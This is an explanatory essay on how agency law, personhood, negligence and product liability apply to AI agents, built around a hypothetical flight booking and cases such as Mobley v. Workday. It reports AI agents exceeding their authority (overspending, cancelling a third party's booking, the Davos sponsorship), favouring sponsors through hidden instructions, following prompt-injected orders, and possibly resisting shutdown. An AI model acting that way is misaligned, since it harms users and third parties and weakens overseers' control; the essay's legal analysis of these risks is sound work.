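# Which existing legal categories fit AI agents acting on a user's behalf

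## What must the law decide when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, that pursues a goal by taking actions for someone. People use AI agents to book travel, shop, write software and handle correspondence. When an agent causes harm or runs up a cost, a court may have to decide who bears the loss. Few statutes address that question directly, so lawyers turn to older categories: agency law (the rules on people who act for others), employment law, product liability, trust law and, where none of those fits, the general rules on carelessness. Judges and legislators developed all of these for people, companies and physical goods, and an AI agent is none of those.

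### What an AI agent does

The user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the system chooses how to reach it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a user who asks for a holiday within a budget. The AI agent splits the job into steps, picks a destination, books the flights and rooms, and downloads the boarding passes. When a person books on an airline's website, by contrast, they pick the flight, read the price and press the button themselves, and the software carries out each step as they order it.

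*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes AI agents from chatbots. If a chatbot drafts an email, the user still decides whether to send it. An AI agent told to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week may compare airlines, enter the card details and complete the purchase before anyone looks. In Yao's terms, the user controls the "what" and the AI agent controls the "how".

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, acknowledges this and lists common features instead: some independent planning and action, over several steps, toward a goal that the user sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise test with four conditions to select 30 products for a survey. The system must make consequential decisions without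 constant input. It must break a broad goal into smaller ones, which in practice meant at least three uses of a tool on its own. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation and handle instructions that leave out a lot of detail.

Much of the legal trouble arises because AI agents fill gaps in their instructions. This makes them useful, but it also means people can disagree afterward about whether the user asked for what happened. Yao recounts an example that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid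 nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorized the agent to arrange access, but it is not obvious whether that included buying it. Yao accepts that the usual legal language about the scope of an authorization could support either answer.

### The people and companies behind it

Several companies may be involved in a single AI agent. The model developer trains the underlying model. The provider builds the AI agent around that model, adding instructions, memory and tools, and supplies it to customers. One company sometimes does both. A deployer is a business that uses an AI agent in its own operations, for instance to answer customers. The user is the person or business that gives the AI agent its task. A third party is anyone else who deals with the AI agent or is harmed by it. IMDA also includes the firms that supply the tools and connections AI agents use to reach other systems.

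| Who | What they can usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in testing; rarely the particular task | The model's training and general safeguards |
| Provider | The instructions and tools it added, and often a log of what the AI agent did | Those instructions and tools, and the points at which the AI agent must stop and ask |
| Deployer | Its own data and customers, but not the inside of the model | Which tasks and accounts to hand over, and which actions need a person's approval |
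| User | The request, and whatever the screen shows | The wording of the task, and any approvals or stop button on offer |
| Third party | The order, message or cancellation that arrives | Nothing in the AI agent |

Staufer and colleagues' survey of the market at the end of 2025 gives some idea of how divided control is. Nearly all of the 30 products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so most providers were building on another company's model. OpenAI supplied both the model and the product for ChatGPT Agent, so it could adjust either one. HubSpot had less control over Breeze, which lets businesses assemble AI agents from templates. It could not anticipate every use its customers would find, and the customers could not inspect the underlying model. Many third parties had no way of knowing that they were dealing with software. For 21 of the 30 products, the survey found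 no documented practice of disclosing this by default.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single entity in such a chain bears clear responsibility. That seems right as a description of who controls what, but it does not follow that the law has nobody to hold liable. Courts have long traced fault along supply chains. The Law Commission points to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which responsibility lay with the producer, not the retailer.

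The provider's design choices often determine whether an agent's mistake takes effect. ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, continued without asking once a task had begun. A provider can also bias an agent's choices without anyone outside the company noticing. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer could use standing instructions, hidden from the user, to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer.

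### Why nobody can sue the AI agent

If a human assistant had run up the Davos bill, the organizers could have considered suing the assistant, but they could not sue the software because it lacks legal personhood. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. The Law Commission describes it as a bundle that commonly includes the power to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it, and legal systems have given forms of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so an entity does not have to be able to think to qualify.

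AI systems do not have legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by leading barristers on how existing English law applies, therefore starts from the premise that an AI system cannot be liable, so liability has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to take the same view for practical reasons, since an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court.

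Air Canada denied liability after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this submission remarkable and held the airline responsible for all the information on its site. The decision does not cover most of what AI agents do, because the chatbot only supplied information and bought nothing. However, it is hard to see why making a purchase should affect whether an AI agent is a separate legal entity.

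An AI agent cannot itself be liable for the harm it causes; only someone else can. Legislators could change that by granting AI systems some form of personhood. The Law Commission lists filling liability gaps among the reasons to do so, but its reasons against include the risk that developers would use the AI system to shield themselves from liability and the difficulty of arranging for it to hold funds. The funding problem seems more basic, because a judgment against a defendant with no assets compensates nobody. A personhood law would therefore also have to specify who provides the assets and how much.

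*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's particular decision, and so keep the benefits while third parties carry the risk. California's AB 316 now bars defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of several defendants should pay.

### The basic terms

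Private law has two main sources of liability, contract and tort. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and a party who breaks it must normally compensate the other. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving or defamation, for which the law imposes liability even between strangers. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarizes the Taskforce's view that contracts will usually allocate losses among the parties in an AI supply chain, and that the tort of negligence is the main basis for liability where no contract exists.

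Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care; the standard example is a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, even when the defendant is not at fault, as when an employer is held liable for an employee's carelessness at work.

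Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a careless driver wrecks a van, the cost of the van is property damage. If nearby shops lose sales while the police close the road, that is pure economic loss, which courts have traditionally been much more reluctant to compensate in negligence. AI agents mostly handle money, bookings and data, so much of the harm they cause will probably be pure economic loss.

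Sometimes the law leaves the victim to bear the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce as saying that under English law, when nobody was at fault and no strict liability rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

Many jurisdictions use the same legal terms but apply different rules. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers both the directive and a companion proposal on AI liability that the European Commission withdrew. Whittaker reports that in England, software on its own probably falls outside the equivalent statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the question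 of who is responsible for an AI agent in the United States as unsettled.

There are few cases so far, and most are American. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds that scholarly proposals rely heavily on the agency law of common-law countries such as England and the United States, and leave out civil-law and other systems. The answers may not apply in countries such as France or Japan.

### Mara's flight and the four questions

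In a hypothetical case, Mara tells her AI agent to book her a flight for under $600. It buys a non-refundable fare for $4,800. It also cancels a band's booking in a travel account that Mara shares with the band, at a cost to the band of $20,000. The AI agent's provider earns a $90 commission on the ticket and never told Mara about it. Nobody told the AI agent to exceed the limit or cancel the band's booking. Mara uses the AI agent herself, so the case has no deployer. The provider built the AI agent on a model from a separate model developer.

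When an AI agent causes harm, the law must decide whom a deal binds, who compensates a third party, who compensates the user, and who owes the user loyalty. Debates about AI agents tend to merge these into the single question of who is liable, but agency law distinguishes them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency law defines a relationship in which a legal agent agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the legal agent must put the principal's interests before its own. Separate rules cover how far the legal agent's authority extends and what protection third parties get.

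A human travel agent can commit her client to a fare, can be liable to those she harms, and owes the client loyalty. Software cannot be a legal agent, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says an AI agent "can owe nothing". The law must therefore ask separately who commits the user, who is liable for harm, and who owes the user loyalty, and the answers may be different people or companies.

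The law must decide whether Mara has a contract with the airline at $4,800. If she does, it must also decide who compensates her, because she may want the money back from the provider. Her loss would be at least $4,200 if she takes the flight, since she was ready to spend up to $600, and could be the full fare if the ticket is useless to her. If she has no contract, the airline is left with a seat it thought it had sold and becomes a third party seeking compensation.

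The band's $20,000 loss raises the question of who compensates a third party. The band never asked the AI agent for anything and may have no contract with the agent's provider. The loss is purely economic, since nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Mara, the provider and the model developer are all possible defendants. If the band recovers the $20,000 from Mara, the next question is whether she, as the user, can recover it from the provider or the model developer.

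The $90 is the smallest sum and the one that compensation rules are least suited to. It came from the seller's side, so Mara may have no loss to claim. But she can object that the company whose system was spending her money did not disclose its interest in the sale. That complaint is about loyalty, and it would stand even if the AI agent had found her a good flight for $550.

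## Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

Software cannot currently be an agent under American law. Scholars disagree about whether that should change and how useful agency law is in the meantime. The reason for excluding software matters because only some of the possible reasons would disappear as software improves.

### The definition, element by element

Courts in the United States developed the rules of agency case by case, and no single federal statute governs them. Lawyers usually look them up in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 1.01, in the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal and the legal agent must both assent to the legal agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

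Mara's half of this is easy. She typed a request, and anyone reading it would conclude that she wanted the flight booked for her.

The agent's consent is harder to establish. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human. Someone builds it, and the builder or a user starts it running. Consenting to be a legal agent means taking on duties that a court can enforce. An AI agent may agree to make a booking, and sometimes refuses tasks, but it takes on no such duties in either case.

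Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, think an AI agent's resemblance to a legal agent is misleading even on the element it seems to meet best, acting on another's behalf, as when Mara's agent entered her name and paid with her card. In computer science, an agent is a tool that extends what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. A travel agent can create a contract between her client and an airline because the law allows one person to stand in for another. A web browser that submits an order form also helps create a contract, but nobody thinks the browser represented the buyer.

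Agency requires that the principal have a right to control the agent, and expecting to benefit from the agent's work is not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a woman sued over a website message that accused her of owning looted paintings. She also sued the site's sponsor, which had given the operator $8,000. The judges all agreed that the sponsor was not vicariously liable, because its agreement gave it no right to decide what the operator published.

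Mara has more control than the sponsor had. She can change the instruction or stop using the product. She may not have time to step in before a purchase goes through, but principals have never had perfect control over legal agents either. The Restatement accepts that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Control is therefore at least arguable, but the definition fails on consent because the AI agent is not a person.

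### An instrument, "at present"

Section 1.04 of the Restatement limits the role of principal or legal agent to individuals, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. The drafters wrote in comment e that a program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" under the common law, and added, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." This groups programs with animals and objects. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the drafters' supporting cases include one in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery and another holding that a dog could not be sued.

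DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, compares a program that makes transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same consequences under agency law as with any other faulty instrument. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for an errand of the employee's own, for which the employer is not liable.

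People who want a different rule have taken encouragement from the words "at present." Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reads them as leaving room for the rule to change as technology advances. He also points out that the drafters cited only one article for their position, from 2000, and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Powell goes further, arguing that the article's description of a machine that simply responds to its programming fits automated systems, which follow set routines in predictable surroundings, but not autonomous systems, which can cope with unplanned events. Powell concludes that agency law should recognize autonomous systems as persons. Failing that, a system could borrow the personhood of a limited liability company that has no human members and acts as the software directs. Powell concedes that state legislatures could prevent this by amending their company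 statutes.

Powell is right that the old description no longer fits, but it is less clear that this affects the rule. DeMott excludes software because it cannot hold legal rights or be subject to obligations, which has little to do with how capable it is. She explains that a child can serve as a legal agent and bind an adult principal to a contract that the child could not make alone. The required level of ability is low, and current AI agents would probably meet it, but they lack the necessary legal status, which engineering cannot give them.

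Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for extending agency doctrine to software in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They suggest that an AI agent could be a "constructive agent", which courts would treat as a legal agent even though it does not meet the full definition. Kolt draws on the book for the idea that agency could be a matter of degree, so the case for applying the doctrine would be stronger for more autonomous systems. An article in Communications of the ACM argues on practical grounds that recognizing programs as legal agents would mainly protect the people who use or deal with them, because a large body of settled rules would then apply.

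This approach is appealing because a court faced with Mara's ticket could draw on two centuries of cases about buyers who exceeded their authority. But the rules in those cases depend on one another. When a human legal agent goes beyond her authority, the principal may escape the deal, and the seller can then sue the legal agent. If the legal agent is software, the principal can still escape the deal, but the seller has nobody to sue. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, makes a related objection: agency stops being useful for the most autonomous AI systems, because it presumes that the system itself can bear responsibility. Chopra and White may have seen the difficulty. Desai and Riedl cite their book as concluding that the law will eventually have to accept personhood for software as it becomes more independent. In that case, extending agency law to software works only once somebody has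 decided who funds the new legal person.

### What a $600 limit authorizes

The rules on authority are still worth knowing because they deal with incomplete instructions, which are a problem for AI agents as well as human ones.

Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants her to act that way. She must actually hold this belief, and it must be reasonable. She also has implied authority to take steps that are necessary or incidental to the task.

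Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. FedEx costs $150, UPS $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant chooses FedEx, which is probably within the assistant's implied authority because the job was urgent, the service is a common one and the boss named no price. If so, the boss must repay the $150, even if the boss would have chosen a cheaper service.

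A spending cap changes the result. *AI Agents and the Law*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, gives the example of a boss who allows an assistant to spend up to $100. If the assistant spends $150 and the extra spending is outside the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the $50 difference.

Mara also set a $600 cap. A human travel agent could not reasonably believe that Mara wanted a fare eight times as high, so the agent would have had no actual authority to buy it. By the reasoning in the $100 example, the agent would owe Mara about $4,200 if Mara took the flight. It is less clear whether a $580 ticket with a $45 baggage fee is "under $600". A non-refundable ticket at $550 is probably fine, because cheap fares often come with that condition and Mara did not rule it out. If Mara had said only that she had to be in Chicago by morning whatever it took, even the $4,800 fare might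 have been authorized. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion must accept reasonable uses of it, including ones she later regrets.

Implied authority can be broad. Desai and Riedl cite a Texas case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Even so, authority to book one person's flight seems unlikely to include cancelling a band's trip. The cancellation was neither a usual nor a necessary step, unless something about the account made it impossible to book without it.

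None of this requires a theory of what goes on inside the software. Kolt notes that it is controversial to say an AI agent "believes" anything, and section 2.01 depends on belief. But a court could drop that half of the test and consider only what a reasonable person would have understood from the same request. It could also borrow the rule that a legal agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification. Kolt sees promise in AI agents trained to treat their users' goals as uncertain, since they would ask more often. A user who must answer ten questions gains little by delegating a flight booking, but one question before the agent spent $4,800 would have been worthwhile.

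Whether the AI agent is a legal agent or an instrument could matter a good deal to Mara. If it were a legal agent, she could argue that it had no actual authority, and the airline would need to show apparent authority, which depends on what her own conduct led the airline to believe. If it is an instrument, the order came from her equipment, and there is no authority for it to exceed.

### What a legal agent owes

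Staying within authority is only one of a legal agent's duties. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues focus on loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, though they acknowledge that scholars list the duties differently.

| Duty | What a legal agent must do | If a human had made Mara's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (sections 8.01 to 8.05) | Act for the principal's benefit, take no benefit from a third party through the position, and not work for the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's property or secrets | Keeping an undisclosed $90 from the sale is a breach, however good the fare |
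| Disclosure (section 8.11) | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know | She should have told Mara the price before paying, and told her about the commission |
| Care (section 8.08) | Show the care, competence and diligence normal for such agents, and more if she has special skills | A competent travel agent checks whose booking she is cancelling |
| Obedience (section 8.09) | Stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions | The fare broke an express limit, and nobody had asked for the cancellation |

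A legal agent can obey every instruction and still be disloyal. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. However, Section 8.06 allows a legal agent to take a commission if the principal consents, provided the legal agent has first disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly.

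Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot meet any of the four duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They say software cannot be loyal to one person when its training, its provider's policies and hidden instructions all influence what it does. It cannot disclose its reasons because it has no reliable access to them. AI agents have no professional standard of care, and they do not reliably follow lawful instructions or refuse unlawful ones.

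Some of these objections seem too strong. Mara needed to know the price and the commission, which ordinary software can display, not how a neural network works. Desai and Riedl observe that a program required to report something has little room to do otherwise, whereas a human can keep quiet. To assess care, a court could start with what it expects of a human travel agent. The objection about loyalty is harder to answer because it concerns whom the software serves.

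### Whose agent would it be?

Agency law, as Cheong and colleagues describe it, assumes one principal and one legal agent. But control over an AI agent is divided among several companies and the user, who often has no contract with most of them. Cheong and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to say who "the principal" is.

Human agency can also involve many parties, and the Restatement has rules for them, so the number of parties alone does not prove this. Two people can act as coprincipals and appoint the same legal agent. With permission, a legal agent can appoint a subagent, but remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Someone who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each side about the other. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that organizations and intermediaries are common, but argue that the law can still break each arrangement down into pairs.

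Their better argument is that a provider can influence an AI agent more directly than an employer can influence an employee. The owner of a travel agency can tell an employee to push a particular airline, but the employee can object or quietly warn the client. She has a reason to, since she is personally liable for her own wrongs. A provider does not have to persuade its AI agent, because it shapes the system's decisions directly through training and through instructions the user never sees. Outsiders can do something similar with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or document so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Researchers have already measured AI agents favoring sponsors and following outsiders' instructions.

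That is a good reason not to expect loyalty from the software, but a weaker reason to stop looking for a principal or a legal agent anywhere in the chain, since every company that Cheong and colleagues list is a legal person.

### Discipline without anyone to punish

Kolt uses concepts from agency law and the economics of delegation to work out what can go wrong with AI agents. He says explicitly that he is using agency law as a lens, not examining whether it applies. The concepts describe the problems well: users know less than the system does, their instructions are incomplete, and the system may serve somebody else. The usual remedies work poorly because agency law relies on people wanting to keep their money, their jobs and their good name.

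Incentives fail because an AI agent has no money to gain or lose. A developer could in theory train it to care about its own funds, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver on the irony that this would create the conflicts of interest agency law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that bad motives are often not the problem. Unlike a disloyal executive, who knows what shareholders want and does something else, an AI agent may be incompetent at an unfamiliar task, which a bonus would not fix.

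Speed and scale make AI agents hard to monitor. Some act faster than anyone could follow, and people delegate work to avoid having to watch it. A second AI system can monitor the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. Monitoring also detects misconduct without preventing or punishing it. Software cannot feel penalties such as the loss of a license or a reputation. A user can still dismiss an AI agent by switching it off, though Kolt warns that this may be disruptive when important work depends on the agent, or difficult if the system resists.

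Desai and Riedl agree with Kolt that software does not respond to penalties as people do, but they disagree with him about what should replace penalties. They find his proposals for inclusivity, visibility and liability too broad for an engineer to implement, and they complain that he neglects the third parties whom agency law also protects. Their own answer starts with the application programming interface, or API, a fixed format in which one program can ask another to do something. To buy a plane ticket, for example, an AI agent has to send the airline's system the right details in the right form, along with a valid means of payment, and a bank's system then has to approve the charge. Either system can refuse the transaction.

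In Desai and Riedl's main example, a shopper asks an AI agent for the best phonograph under $500. The agent queries several stores, presents some options, recommends one at $399 and waits for her approval. The shopper has also asked her bank to alert her to any payment over $250, which gives her a chance to stop the transaction. If she misses the alert, she can dispute the charge afterward. All of this already exists. Desai and Riedl suggest that such checks may keep software within its limits more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit keeps a person within theirs.

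This is partly persuasive for the $4,800 fare. A card with a $600 limit would have blocked the purchase whatever the model did, but somebody has to set the limit. The phonograph example also includes an AI agent that stops to ask, and the survey by Staufer and colleagues found at least one product that did not stop to ask. Mara also can't count on the airline's system to stop the purchase, since an airline has no reason to turn down an expensive order with a valid card.

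The other two losses get past these checks more easily. Cancelling the band's trip required no payment, so no bank was involved, and the travel account accepted the request because it came with a valid login. The provider could add a confirmation step for cancellations, but only if it anticipated the problem. None of these checks would catch the $90 loss, because every system involved did what its owner wanted. Desai and Riedl recognize this gap in *AI Agents and the Law*. They argue that developers, who typically train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, need to add loyalty to the user and disclosure to third parties to those aims. That would be an improvement, but it would rely on the company that earns the commission to carry it out.

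Kolt doubts that AI agents should aim only to be loyal to the user. An AI agent devoted only to Mara might cancel the band's booking on purpose if that got her a better seat. Under his principle of inclusivity, AI agents would also consider other people's interests. He leaves open how to weigh those interests, and Desai and Riedl are right that an engineer would need to know. But the band's $20,000 illustrates his concern, because a duty owed only to the principal does not protect strangers.

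### Duties for something that is not a person

A human legal agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and she has a strong reason to refuse unlawful ones, because she remains liable for her own wrongs even when she acts on orders. An AI agent has no such reason. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors therefore propose "law-following AI", in which the law would place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Developers would have to design the agents to refuse unlawful orders.

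Giving an AI agent duties without rights separates two capacities that section 1.04 keeps together. This avoids some of the objections to personhood, since a maker could not easily use a system that owns nothing and cannot sue to avoid liability. But nobody could collect damages from such a system for breaking its duties. In practice, a duty of this kind would probably work as a standard for judging the companies that design and deploy the AI agent. If so, a legislature could get much the same result by imposing the requirement on those companies directly. One advantage of stating the duty as the AI agent's own is that the existing law for people could supply the content, so nobody would have to write a separate code for software.

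It is less clear that current systems could comply. Training already leads models to refuse many harmful requests, but *AI Agents and the Law* points out that a determined user can run a model that never had that training. Kolt expects simple rules such as "avoid illegal conduct" to help, and thinks AI agents will probably also need subtler rules for interpreting instructions. Mara's case shows why, since her order was lawful and the AI agent had no reason to refuse it, but carried it out badly.

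### What an analogy can still do

If agency law applies only by analogy, as Desai and Riedl recommend, it gives developers a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid. A provider could program its AI agent to treat a stated price as a firm limit, ask before doing anything the request did not plainly cover, and show any commission before the user pays. Desai and Riedl call this soft law, meaning expectations that no government directly enforces. A court might still use the list when another body of law calls for a standard. In a negligence claim against the provider, for example, the judge could ask what a careful human booking agent would have understood by "under $600".

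Comparing the AI agent to a human agent does not make it someone who can be sued. The travel agent who overspent would owe Mara about $4,200, but the AI agent owes her nothing. Under current law, the AI agent is an instrument Mara used, so she must pay the $4,800 unless contract law releases her or she can recover it from a company. The band bears its own $20,000 loss unless it finds a rule that makes Mara, the provider or the model developer liable.

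Treating the AI agent as a legal agent would not even help with the commission. Section 8.02 forbids a legal agent to take a benefit from the other side, but the $90 went to the provider, not the AI agent. The provider can keep the money unless it owed Mara a duty of loyalty itself. Unlike its software, the provider can consent to be Mara's legal agent and can be sued if it breaches the duties of one.

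## Can the company behind the software be the customer's agent?

The company that supplies the software could be the customer's legal agent. On this theory, the customer gives the company a task, and the company uses the software as equipment to do it, as a travel agency might use a reservation system. This avoids the question of whether an AI agent is a person. The theory has advanced furthest in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over software that screens job applications. That software is narrower than an AI agent that shops or books, and no court has yet decided whether Workday is liable to the applicants. *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's September 2026 essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, defends the theory at length.

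### Why Mobley needed the word "agent"

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform, was qualified for them, and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

Those statutes mainly cover employers, and Workday was never going to employ Mobley, so his lawyers needed a category in the statutes that covered a supplier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, they first argued that Workday was an "employment agency". Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. He then alleged that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers.

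On July 12, 2024, Lin dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a law firm's report on the decision, explains that an employment agency under the statute procures workers for employers, and that Mobley had alleged nothing to show that Workday recruited or solicited anyone. Lin accepted the "agent" theory, so she did not need to rule on the "indirect employer" theory.

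Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main statute on workplace discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the age and disability discrimination statutes have similar wording. If Workday is the employers' legal agent, an applicant can sue it directly for its own discrimination, even though the applicant has no contract with Workday and has not sued the employer.

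Mobley had to allege that employers delegated to Workday something they would traditionally have done themselves. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that Lin asked the parties before the hearing whether rejecting a candidate at the first stage was a function "traditionally exercised by the employer". The complaint alleged that Workday's customers had let Workday decide whether to reject a candidate or send him on to an interview. Lin relied in part on a rejection that reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

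Workday replied that its software only applied the employers' own criteria. Lin agreed that a supplier of such a tool would not be a legal agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and drops everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated, but it has delegated nothing to the company that made the spreadsheet. But Mobley alleged that Workday's software was not applying criteria "in a rote way" and instead used machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others.

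The 1:50 a.m. email doesn't show which description is right. Seyfarth points out that Mobley would also have been rejected quickly if an employer had set a simple minimum requirement and he had failed it. Lin did not have to choose, because on a motion to dismiss the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

She also had a practical reason for reading "agent" broadly. If a supplier secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges, employers who used it unknowingly would not have discriminated intentionally, and the supplier would not be an employer. Without the agent theory, nobody would be liable for the supplier's deliberate discrimination.

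Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, but his disparate impact claims survived. Those claims allege that a practice neutral on its face screens out a protected group at a higher rate, and they don't require proof of intent.

### What has happened since, and what the 1.1 billion counts

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective on the age claim, so that other applicants aged forty and over could receive notice of the suit and choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar". Lin found he had plausibly alleged that all the applicants were subject to one policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next,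 but Lin rejected this because the alleged injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

The figure of 1.1 billion applications comes from this stage. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday as telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software during the relevant period, while Chang calls them "processed" applications. In both cases the figure is for applications, not people, and Mobley alone submitted more than a hundred. It also does not show that AI rejected anyone, since a recruiter who reads an application and clicks "reject" in Workday is using Workday's software to reject it. By November 2026, a little over 15,000 people had joined the collective.

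Two rulings in 2026 dealt with Workday's attempts to narrow the case. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes the March 6 order. Workday argued that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims at all. It also argued that courts should no longer rely on the contrary view of the federal regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), because the Supreme Court had ended judges' duty to defer to regulators on unclear statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). Lin rejected both arguments. Judges may still find a regulator's view convincing even when they need not defer to it. She dismissed claims brought under California law by people from outside the state, but allowed the plaintiffs to add facts to support them. She also dismissed a disability claim from a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer.

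The plaintiffs filed a new complaint, and most of it survived in June 2026. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they now alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening systems from California. They also alleged that software could infer illness from gaps in employment. Judge Lin let both sets of claims proceed but struck out a late claim about Asian American applicants. More important for the agent theory, she rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California law where the employer itself would not be. She held that a legal agent can be directly liable for its own actions, so at least under that statute, the supplier's liability does not depend on the customer's.

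The latest filings date from November 10, 2026. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposes this and has asked Lin to dissolve the age collective too. Workday argues that, for most people who joined the collective, there is no evidence its AI features ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many job applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses, and bias would show up in the rates of those outcomes. But according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and offered no opinion on causation. Lin will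 hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Almost four years into the case, she has not found that the software discriminated, or that Workday was in fact anyone's legal agent.

### Does an employer control its software supplier?

Control is the hardest element of agency to establish under this theory, because employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them at work. Chang replies that the law requires a right to control, whether or not the principal uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override a rejection. The Restatement also recognizes agents whose professional judgment the principal has no right to direct. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for the resulting arrangement, in which the employer keeps the formal right to control but the supplier makes the actual choices.

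This shows that the control requirement does not defeat the theory, but it does little to identify who is a legal agent. Almost any business can cancel its software or turn features off, including the business with the spreadsheet. On Chang's account, then, whether Workday is an agent or a mere toolmaker depends almost entirely on delegation. Chang measures this by "decisional weight", meaning how far the supplier's output determines the outcome.

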